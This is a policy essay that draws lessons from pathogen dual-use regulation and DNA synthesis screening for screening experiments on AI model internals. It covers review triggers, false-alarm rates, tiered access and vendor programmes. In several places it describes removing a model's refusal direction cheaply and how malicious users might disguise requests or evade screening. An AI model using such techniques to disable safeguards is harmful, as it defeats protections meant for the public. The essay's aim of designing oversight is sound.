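Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, tried to identify which costs of the select agent rules and dual-use policies would have to be counted. They interviewed researchers, biosafety staff, public health laboratories and companies. They separated direct costs (money, time and frustration) from indirect ones, such as projects that scientists drop, people who leave the field and universities that close a programme. They found some figures for the direct costs but little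 or nothing for the indirect ones, and they made no estimate of their own. They interviewed too few people to show how common any of these losses were.

Their most practical advice is to count the staff time spent on every proposal, including those that are cleared, because an institution has to read them all to find the few that fall under a policy. If a committee spends an hour on each of 500 proposals and a further 20 hours on each of the five that qualify, the further review takes only 100 of its 600 hours. The count should also include time spent waiting, even when nobody is filling in forms.

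Even a study with good records can overestimate how many projects a rule prevented if researchers move to unregulated fields. Suppose scientists begin 100 projects a year in a regulated field and 100 in a similar unregulated one, and after a new rule the numbers are 70 and 90. If the regulated field would also have fallen to 90 without the rule, the rule prevented 20 projects. But suppose ten of the 90 projects moved from the regulated field because of the rule. Without them the unregulated field would have fallen to 80, and the regulated field presumably would have too, so the rule moved ten projects and prevented none. This is a real risk, because Berger and colleagues heard that delays push researchers towards unregulated topics.

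A sound comparison would therefore follow individual scientists as well as fields. It would start before the rule took effect, include draft proposals and informal inquiries, and account for changes in funding. Someone would also have to judge which of the abandoned projects were worth doing, because the rule was intended to stop reckless experiments.

The benefits are no easier to count. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released select agents, none of them for theft, and confirmed only one loss among 3,412 shipments. Nobody has comparable figures from before the rules, so it is unclear whether the rules deterred thieves or there were few to deter.

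### Delay, unclear scope and fear of penalties

People who complain about review tend to treat three burdens as one, though each has a different remedy. The most visible is the time a project spends in review. *'Select agent' clearances delayed*, in The Scientist, reports that in October 2003 the society for microbiology asked the government to postpone the date on which scientists without clearance would have to stop work, because officials had not vetted them in time. More staff or an earlier start would have solved that problem without changing the rule.

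Extra staff do not help a researcher who cannot tell whether the rule applies. *Results of the Survey*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report, gives some evidence of how common this problem is. The organisers invited 10,000 American life scientists to take part, and 1,570 completed the questionnaire. Of those doing research at the time, 16 per cent thought their work had dual-use potential. The questionnaire also described seven kinds of worrying experiment, which nearly match the seven outcomes listed in the 2026 policy. Only 82 people, or 6 per cent, said their work included one, and 30 per cent of those 82 did not regard it as dual-use.

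Those answers are not necessarily mistakes, since an experiment can belong to one of the seven kinds without being dangerous. But they show that scientists who recognise their work in a list may still not think a rule about dual-use research is meant for them. The low response rate makes the percentages unreliable for the whole profession, and people interested in biosecurity were probably more likely to reply.

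Researchers can fear penalties even when the scope of the rules is clear. Morse reports that many investigators worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Early prosecutions under the 2001 law had alarmed scientists, according to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*. FAS's *Science Experiments Blocked Due to Safety Risks* records two cases involving restricted experiments in which institutions paid civil penalties of between $40,000 and $1 million.

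A simplified example shows how delay and the risk of losing funding interact under the 2026 policy. Suppose a researcher thinks her project is probably outside the rules. If she declares it as a possible case, review takes an extra 19 weeks, as it would for the hypothetical Dr Ortiz. If she doesn't declare it and officials later disagree with her, she could lose federal funding for five years, or 260 weeks. At a 5 per cent chance of that, her expected loss is 13 weeks, which is less than the delay, so she will not declare. At 10 per cent, it is 26 weeks, so she will. The break-even point is about 7 per cent. If the project is worth only ten weeks to her, she will drop it at either probability.

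Vague rules and heavy penalties therefore send many harmless projects to the reviewers, which lengthens the queue and the delay for everyone. Removing the penalty for honest mistakes would shorten the queue, but it would also remove the main selfish reason for a researcher who is unsure about the rules to ask. A quick, binding answer on whether a project falls under the rules would work better. If it took one week, she would ask whenever she saw more than a 0.4 per cent chance of trouble, and even the ten-week project could still go ahead if the answer was no.

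### How AI experiments differ from pathogen experiments

The most obvious difference is volume. NIH supported up to 300 projects a year with agents on the older dual-use list, while the European pilot of NDIF's software received over 700 requests in one day. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, that day's requests would take 117 hours, or a working day for about 15 people. But this compares single runs with whole projects, and the 700 requests came from 16 researchers. An internals provider could review projects, as biosafety committees do, though a researcher who can try a new idea for a few cents will stray from the original plan much sooner than one who has to order mice.

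The speed of review matters too. Removing the refusal direction from a large open-weight model costs less than five dollars of computing, so a review that takes months would account for most of the study's cost. Dr Ortiz's extra review takes 132 days, while the best open-weight model in early December 2026 was 93 days behind the closed models on general ability. By the time such a committee ruled on an experiment with a closed model, people might be able to do something very similar on a private copy of an open one, and the review might no longer serve its purpose. Reviews of bird flu research don't have this problem, because the virus doesn't become safer during the delay.

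An altered model also does not spread by itself. A virus can infect even a careful scientist and then people outside the laboratory, so biologists need sealed rooms, and an accident alone can be a disaster. A change to a model's activations at NDIF ends with the run. For most experiments on internals, the concern is what a person does with the answers. This is less reassuring if the altered model can run programs or reach the internet, since it could then do damage before anyone reads the output.

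Some AI results are easier to copy than biological ones, and so harder to contain. A refusal direction is a list of a few thousand numbers that would fit in an email, whereas someone who has the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus still needs skill and equipment to build it. But a refusal direction works only in the model it came from or a closely related one, and only for someone who can change that model's internals. Anyone with enough hardware can do this with an open-weight model, but they could have found the direction anyway. Only the developer and the provider's users can do it with a closed model, so the provider can still prevent most misuse after publication. The advisers who debated the bird flu papers did not have that option, and the provider would lose it permanently if the weights leaked.

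Provider logs could also be far more complete than a laboratory's notebooks. NIH could not get the Wuhan institute's records through EcoHealth and had to ask Boston University who had paid for the hybrid virus. An internals provider runs every operation on its own machines, so it can record them without asking anyone. The log will still not contain the user's purpose or anything the user does with the results on another computer.

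Another difference is that virologists already work under institutional, local and federal rules, as Rasmussen (2026) points out in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, a virologist's satire of AI companies. Dual-use review adds to those rules. Berger and colleagues found that the cost of a new policy depends on how much it overlaps with existing ones. A university with a biosafety committee can assign it the extra reviews. An internals provider usually has no such committee and would have to find and train reviewers and write their instructions, so its costs per project could be higher at first even though the experiments are cheaper.

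### Where the comparison holds

Reviewers in both fields find it hard to infer an experiment's purpose from its methods. The Canberra team that made mousepox deadlier was trying to develop a contraceptive for mice, but its methods would have looked much the same if it had wanted a weapon. An NNsight request that removes refusals looks the same whether it comes from someone testing a safeguard or someone who wants harmful answers. Reviewers therefore have to rely on the applicant's identity, institution and stated plan, all of which a dishonest applicant can fake with enough patience.

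Fine-tuning a model on harmless examples sometimes weakens its refusals, so a researcher may disable a safeguard by accident. A rule that covers only experiments meant to disable safeguards would miss such accidents, just as a review based on the Canberra team's intentions would have missed the mousepox result. Extending the rule to every experiment that might weaken a safeguard would bring in most fine-tuning and put the provider in the same position as NIH with its tuberculosis grants.

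Like a study of bird flu mutations, a study of how refusals fail can also help both defenders and people who would misuse it. This problem remains however the experiment is described, and it is the main reason reviewers so often disagree.

Controls in both fields are also weaker when people can get a substitute elsewhere. Many select agents, including anthrax, occur in nature, and Morse notes that someone with a little microbiological training can isolate them. He warns that regulating laboratory stocks of these agents may have limited benefit and create a false sense of security. The rules are much more effective for smallpox, which no longer circulates. In this respect, open-weight models are like anthrax and closed models are like smallpox, although a closed model's advantage over open ones lasts for months, while smallpox has been gone for decades.

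### Lessons for an internals provider

From 2005 the select agent programme applied the same rules to every agent on its list, although some were far more dangerous than others. Its advisers complained in 2009 that this made legitimate work on the less dangerous agents needlessly hard. A presidential order in 2010 led officials to set stricter security for 13 of the most dangerous agents. A provider can vary its controls by risk from the beginning. It has little reason to treat an experiment on a small open-weight model like one on a closed model with no equivalent elsewhere.

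The disputes over scope carry over almost unchanged, because cheap experiments and good logs don't clarify a vague rule. NIH's specialists and its deputy director could not agree on what belonged on a list. A provider would do well to publish worked examples of what its rule covers, answer doubtful cases within days, and protect anyone who asks first and follows the answer. Its harshest penalty is usually to withdraw access, which is much milder than five years without federal funding. But the risk of losing access could still push a doctoral student whose thesis depends on one hosted model toward a safer topic.

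Long committee reviews are poorly suited to screening experiments on model internals, except perhaps for a handful of projects on the most capable closed models. Biologists' reliance on researchers to report their own results is also a poor fit, since the provider can look for itself. If screening drives users of open-weight models to run private copies, the provider can no longer see their work and has not prevented any of it.

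A provider can also measure the chilling effect of screening far better than NIH could, if it starts collecting data before screening begins. For six months, it could record how many people apply, how many abandon an application, and what kinds of experiments users run. It could then introduce screening on a randomly chosen half of its models and compare the two halves. Users who switch to an unscreened model would distort the result, as in the example of the two research fields, but the provider would see them switch.

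## Screening an experiment before it runs

A provider that screens experiments has to choose what triggers a review. The trigger could be the operation a researcher requests, the model and subject matter, the likely output, or the stated purpose. This choice largely determines how much work the reviewers have and how many harmless studies they delay, so the provider should make it before deciding who reviews and how fast.

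### What should trigger a review

The requested operation is the easiest screening trigger to apply, because two reviewers would rarely disagree about whether a request overwrites activations, computes gradients or changes weights. But it is a poor guide to danger. A researcher studying a safeguard's robustness removes the refusal direction to count how many harmful requests the model then answers, and an attacker removes the same direction to get the answers themselves.

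Some defences change the same part of the model too. In a demonstration Goodfire published with its Ember service, software watched for signs of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to talk a model out of refusing) and responded by turning up the model's refusal feature. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. A rule that sent every change to refusals for review would delay this defence. Limiting the rule to changes that weaken refusals would avoid the delay, but every robustness study would still need review.

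The model and the subject matter are better guides to how much harm an experiment could do. Removing refusals from a closed model with no equivalent elsewhere could do far more harm than removing them from a small open-weight one. Benchmarks of harmful requests include insults and petty fraud as well as weapons, so a provider could limit review to the few subjects where one success might be catastrophic. But tests of dangerous capabilities cover those same subjects, so a trigger based on subject will always catch some of the most useful safety research.

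The likely output of an experiment helps a provider tell a researcher from an attacker more often than anything else in the request. A robustness study may need only a percentage. To save bandwidth, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed NDIF so that it can compute such measures on the server and return only the result. A provider could also use this feature as a safeguard, by letting an experiment run without review if it returns only a summary. The scores for every possible next word would not count as a summary, because they reveal the model's answer.

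Some honest researchers will still need the text of the answers, because automatic scoring can go wrong and they usually check it by reading a sample. Those studies would go to a reviewer, who could release 20 answers instead of 2,000.

The user's stated purpose is the weakest trigger, since anyone can type "robustness research" into a form. It is still worth asking for because the provider can compare it with what the user later runs, and a false statement is a clear reason to close the account.

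A workable rule would combine these. For example, a provider might require review only when an experiment weakens refusals, uses a model without an open-weight equivalent, and returns generated text on one of a few listed subjects. A user who ablates refusals in gpt-oss-20B would not need a review, and neither would a user who does the same to a hosted closed model but gets back only a refusal rate. A user who wants that model's full answers to questions about enhancing pathogens would need one. The rule would have to cover fine-tuning that weakens refusals by accident as well as experiments intended to weaken them. The provider would also have to publish a list of the models it counts as having an open-weight equivalent, and update it as new weights come out. Otherwise, the rule would become as vague as the triggers for pathogen research.

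### What software can check in a request

NNsight sends each experiment as a readable list of operations, so software can inspect it before the model runs. The library covers the 217 basic operations of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks, and a program can establish within moments:

- which model the experiment uses and what text goes in
- whether the experiment changes any activations, and where
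- whether it computes gradients, edits weights or runs a training loop
- which results go back to the user

Not every system allows experiments to be screened before they run. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Garçon, Anthropic's in-house tool, lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. It is much harder to predict what arbitrary code will do, so a provider that wants to screen experiments should consider the format of requests before considering reviewers.

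The list of operations shows less about what a change means. If a user supplies a direction to remove, the server receives a few thousand unlabeled numbers. The provider could compute the refusal direction of each model it hosts and compare the user's direction with it. A cosine similarity close to 1 would be a strong sign that the experiment removes refusals. Intermediate values would be hard to interpret, because the directions for different kinds of refusal partly overlap. The check might flag a study of why a model declines to answer incomplete questions, even if the study doesn't change how the model responds to dangerous ones.

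Alternatively, the provider could test the altered model's behaviour. It would put 100 harmful requests to the model before and after the change, keep the answers to itself and compare the number of refusals. A drop from 98 to 95 could be chance, but a drop from 98 to 30 means the safeguard has gone. The test suits fine-tuning and permanent edits to weights, because the change stays in place throughout, and it would also detect safeguards disabled by accident. It is less suited to brief changes to activations, because the provider would have to repeat it for each new change, generating 200 answers to check an experiment that may need only one. Both methods are proposals rather than established practice, and a provider would have to measure their error rates before relying on them.

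Even a perfect reading of a request doesn't reveal who sent it or why, and a determined user may make a harmful request look harmless. Automatic checks are therefore most useful for clearing the large majority of plainly innocent experiments and for catching honest mistakes.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms if very few users are malicious. Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 monthly sessions are malicious, and its screen catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. The screen would flag 9 malicious sessions and about 200 others.

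The screen catches 9 of the 10 malicious sessions, but it also flags 2 per cent of the 9,990 innocent ones, or about 200. Only about 4 per cent of the 209 flagged sessions are malicious. If each review takes half an hour, reviewing them all takes about 105 hours a month, roughly two-thirds of a full-time job.

The provider can reduce the number of false alarms by checking fewer sessions or by making the screen less sensitive. For example, it might use a narrower trigger and screen only 1,000 of the sessions, including 8 of the 10 malicious ones, with the same accuracy as before. Or it might keep checking every session but raise the threshold for a flag, so that the screen catches 70 per cent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of the rest.

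| | Malicious sessions caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every session | 9.0 | 200 | 4 per cent | 105 |
| Narrower trigger | 7.2 | 20 | 27 per cent | 14 |
| Higher threshold | 7.0 | 20 | 26 per cent | 14 |

The two changes have nearly the same effect on the totals, but the narrower trigger is better because the provider can choose which kinds of attack to miss. Two of the malicious sessions it misses fall outside the rule, and if the provider wrote the rule well, those two matter least, such as attacks on models that anyone can download. With a higher threshold, the provider misses attacks of every kind, including the most serious.

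The narrower trigger would also give researchers far fewer false alarms. If errors are random, a scientist who runs 50 innocent sessions a month has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm when the provider screens everything. The chance falls to about 10 per cent if only five of those sessions meet the narrower trigger. In practice, the errors would fall mainly on people who study refusals, and some would be flagged almost every time unless the provider remembered that it had already cleared their project.

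These figures assume that reviewers recognise every malicious session. That is optimistic for the first row, where a reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 96 per cent of the time and might gradually start doing so. If reviewers miss a third of the attacks, the screen stops six instead of nine. The benefit is smaller still if the users caught can turn to a private copy instead. If nine in ten of them have one, nine catches prevent about 0.9 misuses a month, and each misuse prevented takes about 116 hours of review.

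The estimate of 10 malicious sessions in 10,000 is the least certain number. If only one were malicious, fewer than 0.5 per cent of flags would be correct, and if 100 were, about 31 per cent would be. No provider has published a count, so a new provider should expect its first estimate to be very inaccurate and revise the trigger once it has some results.

### Reviewers, deadlines and appeals

One trained employee could handle the flags in 14 hours a month, or about two working days. That person should have run experiments of this kind, because a reviewer who can't understand the request has to rely on the applicant's description. The provider would also need specialists to consult on the listed subjects, such as a virologist who can judge whether an answer about pathogens is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. The reviewer should not report to anyone responsible for revenue or user numbers.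 Someone outside the organisation should review experiments by the provider's own staff.

Most applicants will first want to know whether they need a review. The provider could promise to answer that within two working days and to decide on the experiment itself within ten. Ten working days is long for an experiment that costs a few dollars, but it is short enough to serve its purpose on a closed model, since it is only about 15 per cent of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed in early December 2026.

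A review deadline has little effect unless missing it has consequences. If late cases are approved automatically, the provider bears the consequences of its own delay, but an attacker may get an experiment through without review when the queue is long. Refusing them automatically shifts the consequences to the researcher and gives the provider little reason to hurry. A sensible compromise is to approve late cases on models where misuse would add little, and to give a senior person a few more days to decide late cases on the most capable closed models. The provider should publish how often this happens.

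The grounds for refusal should be few and public. A provider might refuse because it can't confirm who the applicant is, because the study doesn't need the dangerous text it would return, or because the same question could be answered using a less capable model. It should not refuse to spare the model's developer possible embarrassment, though the temptation is real because the developer can withdraw the model. Often the reviewer can approve the study on a condition instead, such as having the server return scores rather than text.

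Deciding what a study needs is a scientific judgement, and reviewers will sometimes be wrong. Applicants should therefore get written reasons and be able to appeal to someone who had no part in the decision, with the same ten-day limit. Publishing short, anonymous summaries of past decisions would give later applicants the guidance that the federal panel on pandemic pathogens never gave universities.

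Researchers often change their plans for experiments that are this easy to run. If each change needed a new application, they would either stop exploring or stop telling the provider. It is better to approve a range of experiments. Suppose a reviewer clears a doctoral student to remove refusals from a hosted closed model, run 159 benchmark requests and receive the rate of harmful answers. She can then alter different layers of the model or repeat the test as often as she likes. In the third week the rate looks too high, and she asks to read 20 of the answers. The software detects that this request returns text, holds it, and sends it to the same reviewer. The reviewer already knows the project and can reply in a day, and the student continues her other work in the meantime.

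The same arrangement can also handle experiments that weaken safeguards by accident. If a student trains a model on cooking recipes and the automatic test shows that it has mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, the server can block the altered model from returning text on the listed subjects, and the provider can ask the student what happened. The provider doesn't need to suspend the project or penalise the student, because the altered model stays on the provider's computers as long as users can't download the weights.

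### What Goodfire did with Ember

Ember, Goodfire's service for changing model internals, is one of the few such services whose operator has published its safety measures. Goodfire launched it on 23 December 2024 with two open-weight models from Meta, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Users worked with features rather than raw activations. Goodfire extracted these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break activations down into recognisable patterns.

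Using the service did not require much expertise. Bissell (2025), in *Why you should care about AI interpretability*, gave a Llama model an email address and told it to keep the address confidential. The model agreed but revealed the address as soon as he asked. Bissell, who works at Goodfire, looked up the features that were active when the model wrote "confidential", raised one about sensitive information by roughly 60 per cent, and asked again. The model then declined. The demonstration shows how the same controls can strengthen a safeguard, although one success on stage does not establish that the fix is reliable.

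Goodfire described its safety measures in a post on the day of the launch. It removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour so that ordinary users could not turn them up or down. It also monitored and filtered users' inputs and the models' outputs. Safety researchers who wanted to study the removed features could request access by email, and Goodfire would evaluate the request.

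Ember therefore restricted steering based on the concept being steered, whereas a rule about operations would have restricted all steering. Users could steer humour or conciseness freely and needed permission only for a small set of features. This is close to the narrow trigger in the calculation above, and most users don't need a reviewer. The filters provided a second barrier, since an output filter can stop a harmful answer whatever change produced it. But removing features by concept works only if their labels are accurate, and both programs and people can label a pattern of activity wrongly or incompletely.

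The route for researchers was less developed. The post mentions no grounds for refusal, deadline or appeal, and it doesn't give the number of requests granted or attacks blocked. An informal system may be adequate for a small company that knows its users. Ember's early users included Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which used it for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A student without such connections would have had little guidance on what to write in the email.

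The measures protected the hosted service but not the models, whose weights were public. On 10 January 2025, less than three weeks after the launch, Goodfire also announced the release of sparse autoencoders for both models. This helped outside researchers, in line with the company's aims, but it also let a skilled person with suitable hardware look for features without using Ember. Goodfire discontinued Ember's demonstration and programming interfaces in February 2026, according to the updated write-up of Bissell's talk. Researchers who had built their work on the hosted version then needed another way to continue, which is a risk of relying on any provider, however good its screening.

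### How suppliers of synthetic DNA check orders

Companies that make DNA from sequences their customers send them have much more experience of screening requests. A fragment of a pathogen's DNA is usually harmless alone, but a skilled person might use it to rebuild a virus. The danger attracted wide attention in 2006, when a *Guardian* reporter had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. Three years later, five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts.

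Suppliers use software to compare the ordered sequence with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Their staff check who the customer is and whether the order makes sense. According to Battelle's *What are the Components of an Effective Biosecurity Customer Screening Protocol?*, if the sequence comes from a regulated pathogen, members of the consortium also ask for a written description of its intended use and compare that with the institution's work. An order for a toxin gene from a university's toxicology laboratory would probably pass, but the same order from a furniture company would lead to further questions.

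Checking a stated purpose this way is more reliable than having applicants tick a box on a form, because the supplier compares the statement with something it can look up. An internals provider could do the same by checking whether an applicant has published on refusals or works in a group that does. It would have to be careful with newcomers, who have no record to check.

The first check doesn't carry over so well. A DNA sequence largely determines what the product can do, so a match with smallpox is informative whoever ordered it. The harm from removing a refusal direction depends on the questions the user then asks, so an internals provider has a reason to give more weight to the subject matter and the output.

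Screening DNA seems to be affordable, although good figures are scarce. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a paper from an American think tank, argues that mandatory screening is unlikely to let big firms drive out small ones, because the tools are cheap and the market is fragmented. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *List of Companies and Available Tools to Assist Providers and Manufacturers* includes free programs as well as paid services. Even with free software, however, providers have to pay staff to investigate matches, and this expense becomes a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. If checking an order cost $5, for example, it would add 1 per cent to a $500 order but 10 per cent to a $50 one. Experiments on model internals can cost less than $5, so half an hour of a reviewer's time would cost several times as much.

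The share of the market that screens is harder to establish. AEI puts the American share of the world market at 55 per cent, but that figure counts firms whether or not they screen. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy from June 2026, sets two targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) still listed both targets as goals in November.

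Meeting those targets would not stop a determined buyer. If 80 per cent of companies screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, a buyer who chose a company at random would be caught 72 per cent of the time, but one who knew which companies didn't screen could avoid being caught by ordering from them. The IFP strategy therefore also calls for "strategic ambiguity", meaning that policies and disclosures should not let a bad actor easily identify the weak suppliers.

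*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces US policy on nucleic acid screening from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition on federal funding under President Biden, which Executive Order 14292 interrupted in 2025. The 2024 framework required suppliers to state publicly, or to the customer and the funding agency, that they complied, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025). Suppliers also had to report suspicious orders and keep records, but the system relied mainly on their own statements that they were complying.

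The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. When the new policy takes full effect in October 2027, anyone who receives federal funding for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from suppliers on a public list. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a company that trains research staff, describes the main change as a move from self-attestation to verification. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening services, including with simulated attacks.

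To stay on the list, suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) through a service that NIST has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified service has authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

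Privately funded laboratories can still buy DNA from any supplier. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from a security non-profit, points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and that responsible firms have to compete with them. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole US market, and there are bills in both houses of Congress. Providers of access to model internals have the same problem, because a researcher who dislikes one provider's screening can switch to another that doesn't screen.

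Specialists see the new policy as an improvement with gaps. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some key wording vague and expected a much heavier workload for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, noted that the policy doesn't cover machines already in laboratories. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange those machines but don't have to.

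The longest-lasting checks in this industry cover the customer as much as the order, and they work without a committee reading every purchase. Strategic ambiguity is harder to transfer to model internals, because researchers need to know in advance which experiments require a review. A provider can tell them this and still preserve some ambiguity by publishing its trigger for review, deadlines and grounds for refusal while keeping its detection thresholds and test questions private.

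## Granting different users different access

DNA suppliers check the customer as well as the order, and providers of access to model internals can do the same. Under tiered access, a provider vets each user once, with closer checks for those who want to do more, and then lets most of their experiments run without review. This greatly reduces screening but doesn't replace it, because the provider can't tell from a user's identity what they will run later.

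A provider can vary access by who the user is, which model and powers they get, and where the work happens. Users range from anonymous visitors to government testing teams. Powers range from reading the activations of a small open-weight model to fine-tuning a closed model that its developer hasn't released. Work can go through an open interface, which sends results straight to the user's computer, or a supervised interface, which holds some results until a person or a program releases them. The strictest option is a secure site, which is a guarded room or locked-down machine where everything is checked before it leaves.

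A provider that strictly limits one aspect of access can be more lenient about others. For example, an unvetted user can do little harm with a closed model if the provider returns only a percentage as the result. A provider that decides access only by who the user is will vet far more people than it needs to, and will turn away some who could have worked safely under other limits.

### How much access a project needs

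Most such schemes give a researcher the least access that still makes the planned work possible, which Bucknall and Trager (2023) call minimally sufficient access in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to find out how much access different kinds of work require. Tests of a model's abilities mostly required a way to send many prompts automatically, ideally with fine-tuning. Research on a model's inner workings required the ability to read and change both activations and weights. One interviewee doubted that a remote interface could support such work yet. NDIF's software, which appeared the following year, now supports much of it.

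Bucknall and Trager would reserve sensitive access for researchers who have earned more trust, for instance by signing confidentiality agreements and showing that their security is good. These researchers would still get only the access their project requires, so a famous professor who needs a refusal rate would receive only that rate. A board independent of the developer's research could weigh each request. The paper leaves open who belongs in which tier and what counts as research, and most of the disputes are about these two questions.

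*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* applies similar thinking to outside evaluators. It turns its black-box, grey-box and white-box categories into three access levels by adding information about the model and time to work:

- AL1: evaluators send prompts, read the model's chain of thought and can use versions without refusal training or filters.
- AL2: they can also fine-tune the model and see the probability of each word.
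- AL3: they also get full access to activations and gradients, and to the developer's internal test reports.

These levels mostly track how much of the developer's private knowledge an outsider sees, so they are a good guide to what an evaluator can find out but a poor guide to whom a provider should trust. Access to a model that no longer refuses harmful requests belongs to AL1, while full access to the activations of a model that still refuses them belongs to AL3. A provider worried about misuse would often reverse that order.

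The access levels are more useful for deciding how long access should last. The lower two allow at least 20 working days and AL3 allows more, whereas outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to design a new one, so a researcher may gain little from a tier that grants deep access for a few days.

### Which powers and subjects call for more trust

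In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rank kinds of access by security risk. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with Google's support and input from 39 experts. They found that changing a model's internals was the riskiest kind of access. They rated it "high" for tampering with the model, getting past its safeguards, using its abilities to cause real harm, and access that continues after it should have ended. They rated reading internals "high" only for theft and accidental leaks.

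The ratings are expert judgements about closed models, and the paper calls them indicative. They need adjusting for a service like NDIF. "Reading" in this ranking includes reading the weights, which NDIF's users never receive. "Changing" includes permanent edits that affect every later user, whereas a change to activations at NDIF lasts only for that run. Even so, the order is sensible, and it supports giving users more freedom to read a model's internals than to change them.

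The subject matter calls for a separate check, because some questions are harmless from one person and dangerous from another. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who has split a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts. The provider can't tell from the text who is asking, and users can invent any context they type. Wybitul therefore proposes sorting answers into categories and asking for credentials that are harder to fake than typed context. Basic biology would need none, laboratory protocols might need proof of identity, and the most sensitive answers might need a biosafety certificate.

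Wybitul presents the argument as a high-level proposal, though the title is bolder. An estimate in the paper suggests that the burden on a general chatbot would be light, because requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. This figure doesn't apply to a provider of access to model internals, where people who study refusals may send harmful questions all day.

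When a model would otherwise refuse a request, verification only adds an option, since users can prove who they are or accept the refusal as before, but it is a new burden if the model already answers freely. The same reasoning applies to access to model internals. Anyone with an account can already experiment on open-weight models at NDIF, so access tiers there would mostly restrict what users can already do. Tiers could give researchers new access to closed models, whose internals few outsiders can now examine.

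Wybitul also suggests building the check into the model, with specialised modules that switch on for sensitive subjects. But an internals provider's users can edit the model's internals, so a filter outside the model is safer.

### Trusted access for security work

Many security professionals attack systems with the owner's permission, and safeguards meant to stop criminals hinder them too. OpenAI and Anthropic already vet such people and relax the safeguards for those who pass. A provider of access to model internals can learn mainly how to check people from these programmes, since they don't offer that kind of access.

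OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, and it is now part of a product called Daybreak. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level until October 2026 and now has three.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests, research on vulnerabilities |
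| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-ins and tools for them |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests of critical systems such as power grids |

Anthropic includes the same recent models in every tier and changes only the safeguards, while OpenAI varies the models as well. A Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 models keep standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. Individuals can't apply for Red, so independent researchers normally can't get fewer refusals from those models, however good their record.

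Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual needs a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs one recognised proof, such as an industry accreditation. A smaller firm without one can offer several weaker proofs together, including a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a document from recent work. Applicants for Specialized Access must explain what they can't do in the tier below, and Anthropic reviews them in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

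Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has delayed Red Team decisions beyond that target. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it while they wait for a decision on the higher one, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. A provider of access to model internals could adopt both rules with almost no extra work.

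### What evaluators and safety researchers get

Evaluators who test models for danger arrange access privately instead. The non-profit METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final model, a "railfree" version without its usual safeguards, and the unedited chain of thought. This is more access than is usual in the industry, but it corresponds to the model access in AL1. METR's list of what it received does not include activations or gradients.

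No tier scheme can oblige a company to listen to outside evaluators. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that outside tests are of limited use if the company has no such obligation and evaluators can't verify that a model is safe to release.

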